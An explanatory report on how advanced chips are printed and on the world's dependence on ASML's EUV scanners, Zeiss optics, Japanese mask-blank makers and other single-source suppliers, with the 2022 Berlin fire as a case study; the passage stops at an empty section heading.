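# The few firms behind advanced chipmaking: dependence on lithography machines and photomasks, and the security of their supply

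## How a chip is printed, and what it means to depend on a supplier

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that transfers a circuit pattern onto silicon. A machine called a scanner shines light onto a patterned plate (a photomask, or mask) and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that is later cut into many chips. Every advanced chip is made this way, including the processors that train and run AI systems.

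Very few firms supply the machines and masks used to print advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. ASML buys several of its parts from firms that have no competitors, one or two firms dominate some of the steps in making masks, and much of the chip production that relies on these suppliers is in Taiwan. A fire, a bankruptcy or a government decision could stop a supplier on which everyone else depends, and a competitor or a foreign state could steal or copy what that supplier knows. How serious each risk is depends a good deal on what the machines and masks do.

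### The printing sequence

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. Modern chips have up to 100, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Much of the work on a layer happens before a wafer enters the scanner.

The layer starts as a design file. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which own no chip factories (fabs), design the circuit and send it to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. The file describes the layer as a very large set of polygons.

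Those polygons cannot go onto a mask as drawn. *Optical Proximity Correction (OPC)* explains that when features are about as small as the wavelength of the light, the light spreads at their edges and distorts the image in systematic ways, rounding corners and shortening the ends of lines. Computational lithography is software that predicts these errors and deforms the mask pattern in the opposite direction, so that the pattern prints correctly. ASML's *Computational lithography* describes how engineers calibrate the software's models with data from the scanners and from test wafers, so the software contains a good deal of measured knowledge about how real machines behave. A modern chip has trillions of polygons, and *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Nvidia and the Belgian research institute imec, calls computational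 lithography by far the largest computing workload in semiconductor manufacturing.

A mask shop then takes a mask blank, a coated plate with no pattern. For deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the blank is a glass plate with an opaque film. Nearly all materials, including glass, absorb EUV light, so an EUV blank is a mirror with an absorbing film on top. The shop draws the corrected pattern with electron beams and etches the film to match. Drawing is slow, and more intricate shapes make it slower. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), a forecast by specialists from across the industry, notes that for this reason mask shops now use writers with many parallel beams. The shop then inspects the mask and repairs the flaws it finds by adding or removing tiny amounts of material. Any flaw it misses can reappear in every exposure the scanner makes from that mask.

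Once the mask is ready, the fab coats a wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The scanner prints the mask pattern at a quarter of its size onto one field of the wafer, at most 26 by 33 millimetres on ASML's immersion machines, then moves the wafer and prints the next field. A developing fluid washes out part of the resist, and the rest shields the wafer while etching removes the material in the gaps. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, deposits fresh material and starts on the next layer.

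An electron beam could draw the pattern directly on the wafer without a mask, and the Hangzhou city government has announced a Chinese machine that does this. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the beam works point by point. This is far too slow for making chips in volume, so the machine can't replace the scanner. Mask shops can use the slow beam because they write each mask only once, and the scanner then copies the pattern onto wafers.

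### Why wavelength limits feature size

Light of a given wavelength prints features only down to a certain size. ASML gives the relation, which physicists know as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect and focus. A larger aperture collects light at steeper angles, which carries finer detail. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the angle and shape of the illumination and the corrections to the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but only to the physical limit of 0.25.

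Immersion DUV scanners use light of 193 nanometres and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water the numerical aperture could not exceed 1; with it, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, it reaches 1.35. EUV scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Since no lens material lets that light through, they focus it with mirrors in a vacuum, and the standard models have a numerical aperture of 0.33. Take a k1 of 0.3, which is demanding but realistic:

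- immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

This is the width of one line in a dense row of equally wide lines and gaps. The pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is twice that, or about 86 nanometres for immersion DUV and 25 for EUV.

Actual machines come close to these figures. ASML quotes 38 nanometres for its NXT:2000i immersion scanner under the most favourable illumination, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. Reducing k1 further would gain almost nothing, since even at 0.25 the same optics would only reach 36 nanometres. An EUV scanner reaches 36 nanometres with a k1 of nearly 0.9, so it needs hardly any of the refinements that immersion does. The newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture to 0.55, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* gives their resolution as 8 nanometres.

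### Node names and multipatterning

TSMC began making "7 nm" chips in 2018 with immersion scanners, whose limit is 36 nanometres. This was possible partly because "7 nm" is not a measurement. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length. Until the mid-1990s the label matched both the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches it on and off) and half the pitch of the metal wiring. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* describes how these dimensions then diverged. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates and a wiring half-pitch of 40 nanometres. The labels kept shrinking anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the distance from one gate to the next in today's "2 nm" class as about 48 nanometres, the same figure Moore's article gave for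 the "5 nm" generation. Node names are still useful for ranking one company's processes, but for little else.

Even so, the actual dimensions of a 7 nm chip are too fine for a single immersion exposure. With immersion lithography, the fab therefore prints one fine layer in several exposures, which is called multipatterning. In the simplest version, it splits the pattern over two masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. A related technique needs only one fine exposure. The fab grows a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two ridges in its place. Repeating the process gives four.

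Multi-patterning requires more masks and more passes through expensive machines, and it creates more chances for the patterns to land slightly out of line. Misalignment lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* reports that immersion lithography needs double patterning at 16 and 14 nm, quadruple at 7 nm and perhaps eightfold at 5 nm, which engineers regarded as close to unworkable. The formula shows why even double patterning is not enough at 5 nm. Moore gives a wiring pitch of 36 nm for these chips, but the best immersion scanner can print a pitch of only 76 nm in one exposure. Two perfectly interleaved exposures would reach 38 nm, while EUV can print the layer in one exposure.

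EUV still sometimes needs multipatterning. By the formula, a standard EUV scanner should manage a pitch of 25 nanometres, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* describes 28 as still difficult in one exposure. At this scale, so few particles of light reach each feature that chance variation spoils some of them. Using more light reduces these defects but slows the scanner, so two quick exposures sometimes cost less than one slow one.

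AI processors need these processes because their performance depends on packing many transistors into a small area and moving data between them with little energy. CSIS holds that the most advanced AI systems are possible only because of EUV. That is fair for the leading chips, but some AI chips can be made without EUV. Chinese fabs make 7 nm processors on immersion machines, though they produce fewer chips and the chips are weaker. Fabs that have EUV use it for the layers with the smallest features and use the older DUV technology for the rest. Makers of DRAM, the working memory beside the processor, have also adopted EUV.

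### Where the steps take place

No country can do the whole sequence by itself. The table lists the main contributions.

| Country | Main part in printing advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Assembly of DUV and EUV scanners |
| Germany | Lenses and mirrors for scanners; lasers for the EUV light source |
| Austria | Multi-beam writers for EUV masks |
| United States | EUV light source; computational lithography software; chip design |
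| Japan | Mask blanks, mask inspection machines, photoresist; some DUV scanners |
| Taiwan | Most production of advanced processors, with the masks for it |
| South Korea | Advanced memory chips and some advanced processors |

The European countries in the table build the equipment but buy very little of it. In September, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had made no sales there that year. Practically every new scanner is therefore an export, so governments can influence its sale through export controls.

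### Three measures of dependence

People who call a supplier "critical" may mean any of several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Market share is the easiest measure to look up. ASML had 98.7 per cent of the immersion DUV market in 2024 and Nikon of Japan had the rest, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In EUV, ASML's share is 100 per cent. These shares depend on how the market is defined. CSIS, looking at lithography machines of all generations, names ASML and Nikon together as the dominant makers. More importantly, market share measures past sales, not what a chipmaker could do next month if deliveries stopped.

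To judge dependence on a supplier, one has to ask whether a substitute exists today and whether a buyer could get enough of it. Nikon's 1.3 per cent share means that a second working design for immersion scanners exists, but nobody could equip the world's fabs with it at short notice. EUV scanners have no second maker. Multipatterning on immersion scanners is a partial substitute for EUV, tolerable at 7 nm and poor below that. ASML has no spare capacity either. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, wrote in October that demand for its machines would probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. However, a scanner already in a fab can keep printing after deliveries end, for as long as the fab can find spare parts and people to service it, so a cut-off hurts expansion first and existing output later.

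The last measure of dependence is how long it would take to replace the supplier. ASML's first prototype EUV machine, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light. The company took until 2018 to reach 250 watts, enough for volume production at 125 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. AI Futures Project counts 23 years from the industry consortium of 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. From this record, it estimates that China might have its own commercial immersion DUV machines good enough for 7 nm in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. These estimates rest on the history of a single company. A latecomer knows which approaches failed and may have state funding, but it may also lack the experienced suppliers and demanding customers that ASML had. Still, the timescale is probably right. IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026) reports that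 even ASML, with all its suppliers in place, introduces a new machine platform only every ten to fifteen years.

The same questions apply to ASML's own suppliers. About 80 per cent of its bill of materials comes from other firms. It has some 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. Some suppliers are single-source, meaning that ASML can at present get the part from nobody else. Each of these has a market share of 100 per cent, but some would be much harder to replace than others. Sometimes no other firm knows how to make the part, and a replacement could take a decade. In other cases another firm could make it, but nobody has paid for a second production line and the necessary tests, and replacing the supplier might take only months.

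### Four ways the technology leaves its owner

Buyers ordinarily get lithography machines through a licensed sale. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country or reach a given buyer. Once ASML has any licence it needs, it can ship. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. A buyer can use the machine to print chips but doesn't learn how to build one from the purchase. Governments can also see and block licensed sales more easily than other routes.

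Theft of files is different because copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months. The files may be drawings, source code or process settings. The law protects them as trade secrets, a category for valuable information that its owner keeps confidential instead of patenting. AI Futures Project notes that hackers from China have broken into ASML several times and that a former employee took secrets to China, an incident ASML thought unlikely to be material to its business. Stolen files give a thief only part of what matters in this industry, because much of it was never written down.

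The unwritten part is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and take with them when they change jobs. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed seven experts, who rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The panel was small, but what is publicly known of China's EUV project supports its rating. It is hard to stop knowledge from leaving this way. Engineers may lawfully take their general skills to a competitor, but not their employer's secrets, and the line between the two is often unclear. Privacy law limits how far ASML can keep track of former staff, and its contracts with them are hard to enforce once they are in China.

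Finally, a buyer can take a machine apart to study it. The machine may have been sold legally under licence years ago, or the parts may come from second-hand dealers through intermediaries who hide the real customer. Dismantling a machine reveals its dimensions, materials and layout, but much less about how to make it. For example, ASML's EUV mirrors are smooth to within less than the thickness of an atom, and an engineer who measures one learns how smooth it has to be, but not how to polish it. AI Futures Project thinks that putting the machine back together teaches more, because the people doing it pick up some of the tacit knowledge, and that practice on DUV machines may help with EUV too.

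## The EUV machine: one maker in the Netherlands and its single-source suppliers

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025. It assembles them at Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands, but a reliable supply for chipmakers also depends on a subsidiary in California, two German companies and a few other plants.

### From tin droplet to wafer

ASML makes its 13.5-nanometre light from tin, because no lamp or conventional laser gives enough light at that wavelength. Inside a vacuum vessel, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each roughly 0.025 millimetres wide. A first laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. Tin plasma radiates strongly around 13.5 nanometres, and a curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and sends it into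 the scanner.

Cymer, a San Diego company that already made lasers for DUV scanners, developed the light source. The project fell years behind schedule, and ASML bought Cymer in 2013 to speed up the work. The drive laser comes from Trumpf, a family-owned maker of machine tools and industrial lasers in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. It is a carbon dioxide laser, a type factories use to cut steel, with a chain of amplifiers to make the pulses strong enough.

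Each exploding droplet also throws off tin, which can settle on the collector and dull it. ASML has worked on the problem with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government lab that has long simulated plasmas. The work aims to turn more of the laser's energy into useful light, raise the power and reduce the debris, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication.

Carl Zeiss SMT, in Oberkochen in southern Germany, makes the mirrors. These are multilayer mirrors, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* explains, each with 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. A single boundary between layers reflects very little EUV light, but each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, half the wavelength, so the weak reflections reinforce one another. One group of mirrors, the illuminator, shapes the beam and directs it at the mask. Six more project the mask's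 image onto the wafer.

During an exposure, the mask and the wafer each sit on a moving stage. The mask must move four times as fast as the wafer, because its image on the wafer is a quarter of its size, and the two must stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

| Part of the machine | Maker | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer, owned by ASML | San Diego, United States |
| Drive laser | Trumpf | Ditzingen, Germany |
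| Collector, illuminator and projection mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT | Oberkochen, Germany |
| Wafer tables and clamps, mask chucks | ASML Berlin, formerly Berliner Glas | Berlin, Germany |
| Modules that hold and move the mask | ASML | Wilton, Connecticut, United States |
| Final assembly and testing | ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands |

### The light budget

The source and the mirrors are the hardest parts to make, and simple arithmetic shows why. Even a very good multilayer mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the EUV light that reaches it and absorbs the rest. Between the plasma and the wafer, the light bounces about eleven times: once off the collector, about three times in the illuminator, once off the mask and six times in the projection optics. The share that arrives is therefore at most

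0.7^11 ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent.

Engineers quote the power of an EUV source after the collector, and the light then reflects ten more times before it reaches the wafer. Each reflection keeps at most about 70 percent of the light, so of the 250 watts that ASML reached in 2018, at most 250 × 0.7^10, or about 7 watts, could reach the wafer. The real figure is lower because gas in the machine and imperfections in the coatings also absorb some light. The drive laser needs at least 20 kilowatts to produce those 250 watts, so less than 1/2,500 of the laser's power reaches the wafer.

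The losses multiply with each reflection, so slightly worse mirrors lose much more light. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent of the light that hit it, less than 1 per cent would reach the wafer. A competitor with such mirrors would need a source more than twice as strong as ASML's to expose wafers at the same speed, or would have to accept a slower machine. A slower machine is less of a problem for a state that wants a few chips at any price than for a company selling to TSMC.

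But a more powerful source makes the mirrors harder to build, because the light they don't reflect heats them, and a mirror that expands by a fraction of a nanometre blurs the image. The source and the mirrors therefore have to improve together. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025, four times the 2018 level, but has not yet turned it into a product. Its current standard model exposes 220 wafers an hour, 37 per cent more than the previous one, partly because its source is stronger.

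### Suppliers, plants and customers

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, warns about these supplier dependencies and describes them in some detail. The warning itself means little, because listed companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk, but the details are more informative.

Only about 900 of ASML's 5,100 suppliers provide parts and modules for its products. The other 4,200 or so supply things that don't go into them. ASML says its reliance on single suppliers has grown with the business, especially for EUV, where the parts are so specialised that buying from two firms often makes no economic sense. In many cases it follows a principle it calls "single sourcing, dual competence", which means buying a part from one firm while making sure it could also be made in a second place. This shortens the delay if the first firm fails.

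Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, under an exclusive arrangement, and its capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. If Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a long time, ASML writes, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". This risk also applies to DUV machines, because Zeiss makes their lenses too. Like most of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss has only a few factories.

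Zeiss has little reason to end its partnership with ASML, which goes back more than three decades. ASML's *Annual Report 2022* describes the partnership as "two companies, one business". In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 per cent of Carl Zeiss SMT, just short of the share that would let it block major decisions under German company law. It also agreed to help fund the larger mirrors for the 0.55-aperture machines. No other customer could use these mirrors in such numbers. A commercial split is therefore unlikely, and an accident at Oberkochen is the more serious risk.

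The light source would probably be easier to replace than the optics. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that competes with Cymer in DUV lasers, spent years developing its own tin-droplet source, using laser amplifiers from Mitsubishi Electric. No production scanner ever used it, and restarting the work would take years, but Gigaphoton did get the source to run. Nobody outside Zeiss has publicly shown a full set of projection mirrors good enough for a modern production scanner.

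ASML's machines also depend on magnets that contain rare earths. China restricted exports of several of these metals in 2025, then suspended some of the rules for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers.

ASML has its own factories in nine places: Veldhoven, Eindhoven and Oirschot in the Netherlands; Berlin; Wilton and San Diego in the United States; Pyeongtaek in South Korea; and Linkou and Tainan in Taiwan. The plants can't easily replace one another, since San Diego builds light sources and Berlin builds clamps. ASML warns that it might not find alternative capacity after a major disruption, and that it is not fully insured against one.

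ASML also depends on its employees' knowledge. It employs more than 44,000 people, and 52 per cent of them have been there for less than five years. The engineers it needs are scarce, and other industries rarely train them. ASML has already lost some of its knowledge of the PAS 5500, a DUV scanner it introduced in the early 1990s and wants to keep running until at least 2035. Experienced engineers are retiring and suppliers have stopped making some of the electronics, so ASML now has to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A competitor trying to copy an EUV scanner would have a much harder time, even with a scanner and some stolen drawings to work from.

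ASML's sales are just as concentrated. In 2025 two customers accounted for 38.0 per cent of them, and the largest alone for 23.9 per cent, up from 16.6 per cent the year before. ASML doesn't name the largest, but it is probably TSMC, since Taiwan accounted for 25.5 per cent of sales and South Korea for 25.0 per cent. China accounted for 29.1 per cent, none of it from EUV scanners. A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore cut ASML off from about a quarter of its sales and two of its own plants.

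These customers have some bargaining power because ASML could hardly replace either of the top two. That power would not help them in a shortage, since they could not order the machines from anyone else.

### How one maker was left

ASML's later dominance was not obvious in the late 1990s, when Nikon held half of the world market for lithography machines and American makers together held less than a tenth. ASML had started in 1984 as a joint venture of the electronics company Philips and the equipment maker ASM International. Winston, who writes a newsletter on technology supply chains, points out that Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and much of their own hardware. ASML lacked the capital to do that, so it bought lenses, motors and stages from other firms and concentrated on making them work together. This reliance on outside suppliers now looks like a weakness.

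EUV lithography began as government-funded research in several countries. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. In the United States, the work grew out of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. By the mid-1990s the American laboratories were losing their funding for it.

*Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile published by the optics and photonics society SPIE, recounts how Intel stepped in after its research director, John Carruthers, concluded that the company had to bet a billion dollars on an industry-wide EUV project. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, pounded the table in anger, but Gordon Moore, its co-founder, saw no alternative. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola set up a consortium called EUV LLC, which contracted with the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia national laboratories.

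The US government paid for the earlier research, but chipmakers paid for the 1997 programme, so the common description of it as US-funded is only half right. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) put the chipmakers' contribution at $250 million over three years, to cover all of the laboratories' EUV development costs. According to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008), the programme was later extended to six years.

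The consortium wanted machines and did not much care who built them, so it negotiated with foreign makers, including Nikon. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the dispute that followed. Critics feared that Nikon would take technology from federal laboratories to Japan and drive the remaining American lithography companies out of business. Supporters answered that the chipmakers were paying and had a right to the best supplier, and that export controls and rules favouring manufacture in the United States gave enough protection.

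Nikon never became a partner, but ASML did. ASML had formed a European research consortium in 1998 with Zeiss and the British company Oxford Instruments. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported its contract with the Americans in June 1999. In return, ASML reportedly promised to do research and manufacturing in the United States. ASML was not yet certain that EUV would work and was also studying a rival method that used electron beams.

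The last American maker of advanced scanners, Silicon Valley Group, had also joined the programme. ASML bought the company, including its plant in Wilton, in 2001 for about $1.6 billion in shares. The US government delayed the purchase for months, largely because a Silicon Valley Group subsidiary made precision optics for military use. ASML agreed to try to sell that subsidiary.

Japan had its own national EUV programme, so exclusion from the American one can't fully explain why Nikon and Canon failed. Nikon built a full-size prototype around 2008. But the technology needed another ten years of spending before it earned anything, and during that time Nikon was losing to ASML the immersion sales that would have had to fund it. Canon had already fallen behind in advanced scanners and turned to a different technique. Both eventually stopped developing EUV scanners.

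ASML relied partly on its customers' money during the same years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung, the three biggest chipmakers, together bought about 23 per cent of its shares for some €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research, mainly on EUV and larger wafers. ASML was by then the only company still likely to finish EUV. If the three had split the money between ASML and Nikon, both companies might have finished EUV machines, or neither might have. The chipmakers have since sold most or all of their ASML shares.

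### What hold the United States has

The law behind the 1997 agreement doesn't support the common claim that the US government owns the basic EUV technology, merely licensed it to ASML, and can therefore decide who gets the machines. Schacht and McLoughlin explain that a laboratory could grant its industrial partner ownership of an invention, or a licence to it, in advance. The government always kept a free licence to use the inventions for its own needs, but that licence doesn't let it stop anyone else from selling. The programme ended in 2003 and patents normally last 20 years from filing, so nearly all of the programme's patents will have expired.

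The United States has stronger control over ASML's exports through the companies ASML bought. One of them, Cymer, builds the light sources in San Diego. Every EUV scanner needs one, and US export law applies to them when they leave the country. ASML confirms that it needs export licences for EUV systems under both Dutch and US law. US rules also restrict what American citizens and residents may do to support advanced fabs in China, wherever the machine was built. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to some goods made abroad with US technology.

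ASML could escape some of this only by moving its light-source work out of San Diego. It would have to rebuild a specialised plant and either persuade its engineers to leave California or train new ones. This would take years, and the US government could also restrict the transfer of the know-how.

The United States can stop an EUV scanner from being finished or shipped, but it can't build one, because the mirrors and the drive laser come from Germany and the assembly know-how is in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. The Dutch and German governments could in principle also withhold what their countries supply.

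### Efficient specialisation or single point of failure

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that the market has room for only one maker. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. If half of that went on EUV, it would come to about €50 million for each of 48 machines. Two makers with the same costs and half the market each would have to recover about €100 million per machine, which sells for roughly €200 million. Suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf would face the same problem. A second maker would need either much higher prices or a permanent subsidy.

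Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2022 that a Chinese rival would find it extremely difficult to reproduce ASML's whole network of component suppliers, according to *ASML sales boom continues as Intel places high-NA order* (2022). Wennink had an interest in telling investors this, but the light budget supports his claim. A rival would have to get the source, the mirrors and the stages right together, and no single company has all that knowledge.

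On the other view, the same facts mean the system has no backup. If Zeiss's plant in Oberkochen burned down, the supply of new scanners, including DUV ones, would stop for everyone. The cost argument compares the cost of one maker with the cost of two but leaves out the cost of a failure. ASML and Zeiss would bear only a small part of that cost. ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, while the chip industry sold $631 billion worth of chips in 2024, and the products that contain those chips are worth far more. So even a well-run ASML will spend less on spare plants and stocks than its customers, taken together, would want.

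An outage of a few months would mainly delay new fabs, but one lasting several years would be more serious, particularly because demand for AI chips is growing.

### The fire in Berlin

During the night of 2 January 2022, a fire broke out at one of these single sources, the Berlin plant that ASML acquired when it bought the optics maker Berliner Glas in 2020. Data Center Dynamics, citing the fire department, reported that an automatic cleaning system had caught fire and that the fire covered 200 square metres on the second floor of a three-storey building. Firefighters put it out within hours, and nobody was hurt.

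The fire affected a small area, but it included part of the production line for EUV wafer clamps. Older scanners can hold a wafer flat by suction, but EUV machines work in a vacuum, where suction is impossible. Their clamps use electric charge instead, and have to keep the wafer flat to within nanometres while the stage accelerates. Each clamp takes about a year to make. Wennink later said he had been "scared to death" by the first news of the fire.

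ASML (2022) reported that by 7 January the plant had restarted production of DUV components and that it expected to make up for the disruption to them. Smoke had affected an adjacent building, but the rest of the site was working normally. ASML was still drawing up a recovery plan for the clamps and could not rule out delays to new EUV machines or to the servicing of existing ones. On 19 January it said it expected no significant effect on its output for the year. Wennink credited staff in Berlin, Veldhoven and Wilton, but the Berlin plant's good stock of finished clamps seems to have been the deciding factor.

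ASML shipped 54 EUV systems in 2022, one fewer than planned, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call*. The fire may not have caused the shortfall, because parts were short across the industry that year. Nor is the fire needed to explain why sales grew by 14 per cent instead of the forecast 20. ASML had begun to ship machines before final testing, which delayed about €3.1 billion of revenue until the next year (ASML, 2023). The same results mention an insurance settlement for the fire. None of these announcements gives a date for the full recovery of the clamp line.

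The fire is good evidence that relying on a single source need not cause a shortage if someone keeps enough stock. It is weaker evidence about worse cases. The fire damaged only part of one line, in a plant that ASML owned and could send its own engineers to. ASML could not have built more machines later to catch up, since demand was already 40 to 50 per cent above what it could deliver. Without any stock, it could have lost most of a year's output waiting for a part that takes a year to make. Large mirrors are also far more expensive to stockpile than clamps, and Zeiss can hardly build up a reserve while its capacity limits ASML's sales.

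### Alternatives to ASML

Several companies in the United States and Japan are developing ways to print fine patterns without ASML, or with less of its supply chain. As of the end of 2026, no chipmaker is known to use these methods to mass-produce advanced processors.

Canon has come closest to a commercial alternative to EUV. It has offered a nanoimprint machine for sale since October 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. The machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist on the wafer and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, so it needs neither an EUV source nor Zeiss's mirrors. Canon says the machine can print lines as narrow as 14 nanometres, close to what a standard EUV scanner prints, and that it costs much less and uses much less power.

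The difficulties of nanoimprint lithography come from the contact between template and wafer. A speck of dust can spoil the imprint or damage the template, and the machine aligns successive layers less accurately than a scanner does. The template is also harder to write and inspect than a photomask, because it must carry the pattern at its final size, while a photomask carries it four times larger. Memory makers have shown the most interest because memory chips contain spare cells and so tolerate some defects, far more than processors do.

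Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to replace the EUV scanner. It came out of secrecy in October 2025 with $100 million from investors and published images of very fine patterns that it had printed with X-rays from a compact particle accelerator. X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so in principle they can print finer features. The company plans to run its own fabs in the United States rather than sell machines, and has spoken of producing chips by 2028.

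That date looks very optimistic. ASML had printed good test patterns with EUV long before its machines were fast and reliable enough for volume production. Substrate would have to make the same improvements and also learn to run an advanced chip factory, which only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now. IBM and others spent many years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s and gave up, partly because the masks were too hard to make.

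xLight, of Palo Alto, has a narrower aim and more government support. It wants to replace the tin-droplet source with a free-electron laser, which sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through a row of alternating magnets so that they give off EUV light. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) announced a final award of $150 million in June for a prototype at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York. Under the terms proposed earlier, Manufacturing Dive reported, the Commerce Department would receive $150 million of equity in the company.

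If it works, such a laser could supply more power than tin droplets, with no debris to dull the collector. But it would replace only what Cymer and Trumpf supply. The fab would still need scanners from ASML and mirrors from Zeiss, and the stronger light would heat those mirrors more. Since Cymer is already in California, the project would do little to reduce American reliance on foreign suppliers beyond removing the need for Trumpf's German drive laser.

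Converge Digest describes a plan to place the laser outside the fab building and share its light among several scanners, which could create a new weak point. A broken light source now stops one machine, but a fault in a shared laser would stop every scanner connected to it unless the fab pays for a spare.

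## The EUV photomask: blanks, writing, inspection and the mask shops

ASML sells scanners but not the masks that go into them. The largest chipmakers make their own EUV masks, but they rely on outside suppliers for the materials and machines, and more of the main suppliers are from Japan than from any other country. An advanced processor needs 80 or more masks, around 20 of them for EUV, and a fab can't finish the chip if even one is missing.

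### Why a mask must be nearly perfect

The scanner copies a flaw on the mask into every field it prints, so the flaw does more damage than a speck of dust on a wafer, which usually ruins one chip.

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 complete fields of 26 by 33 millimetres. The largest AI processors nearly fill a field, so each field holds one chip, and a mask flaw in a critical place can ruin all 65. In an hour, a scanner printing 220 wafers would produce more than 14,000 faulty processors. Phone processors are much smaller. If eight share a field, the flaw affects one in eight, so a mask defect can ruin every chip only when the chips are very large.

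Fabs look for such flaws by inspecting sample wafers for the same error at the same place in every field. If they find one before etching, they can wash off the resist and print the layer again, but after etching they usually have to scrap the wafers.

### The blank

An EUV mask starts as a square glass plate six inches wide. Like the scanner's mirrors, the finished mask absorbs part of the light, so the plate warms up while the scanner runs. The glass in DUV masks would expand too much. It grows by about 0.5 parts per million for each degree, and the patterned area is up to 132 millimetres long:

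132 mm × 0.5 / 1,000,000 = 66 nanometres per degree.

The image on the wafer would stretch by a quarter of that, or about 16 nanometres, which is wider than the finest EUV line. A scanner can correct an even stretch, but the plate heats unevenly. EUV blanks therefore use glass with a little titanium in it, which expands roughly a hundred times less.

The blank maker polishes the plate and coats it with the same kind of molybdenum-silicon mirror that Zeiss puts on its optics. It then adds a thin layer of ruthenium to protect the mirror and, on top of that, the absorber, a tantalum-based film that the mask shop later etches into the pattern.

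The worst defects are bumps and pits buried in or under the mirror. The layers above a bump follow its shape, so light that reflects there travels a shorter path than the light beside it, by twice the height of the bump. The two waves cancel when the difference reaches half a wavelength:

2 × height = 13.5 / 2, so height ≈ 3.4 nanometres.

A bump about a dozen atoms high beneath the mirror can be enough to print as a dark spot, and nobody can reach it without destroying the mirror. The usual remedy is to hide the bump under the absorber. The blank maker records where each defect lies, and the mask shop shifts the whole pattern slightly to cover it. This works for a few small defects but not for many, since each one leaves fewer positions for the pattern. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2018 that blank makers had cut the number of defects per blank from hundreds to single figures. The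 best blanks then cost more than $100,000 each, about ten times as much as a DUV blank.

According to the industry survey *EUV mask technologies* (2024), many companies tried to make EUV blanks, but only AGC and HOYA, both Japanese, reached mass production. AGC, formerly Asahi Glass, makes its blanks at a subsidiary headquartered in Koriyama, Fukushima prefecture (AGC, 2018). AGC (2023) describes itself as the only producer that handles every step from glass to coating, which implies that HOYA buys its glass from others. Corning, in the United States, is one maker of suitable glass. HOYA made its EUV blanks in Japan in 2018 and was then planning a second production line in Singapore, so a single earthquake is unlikely to stop both companies completely.

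### How large HOYA's share is

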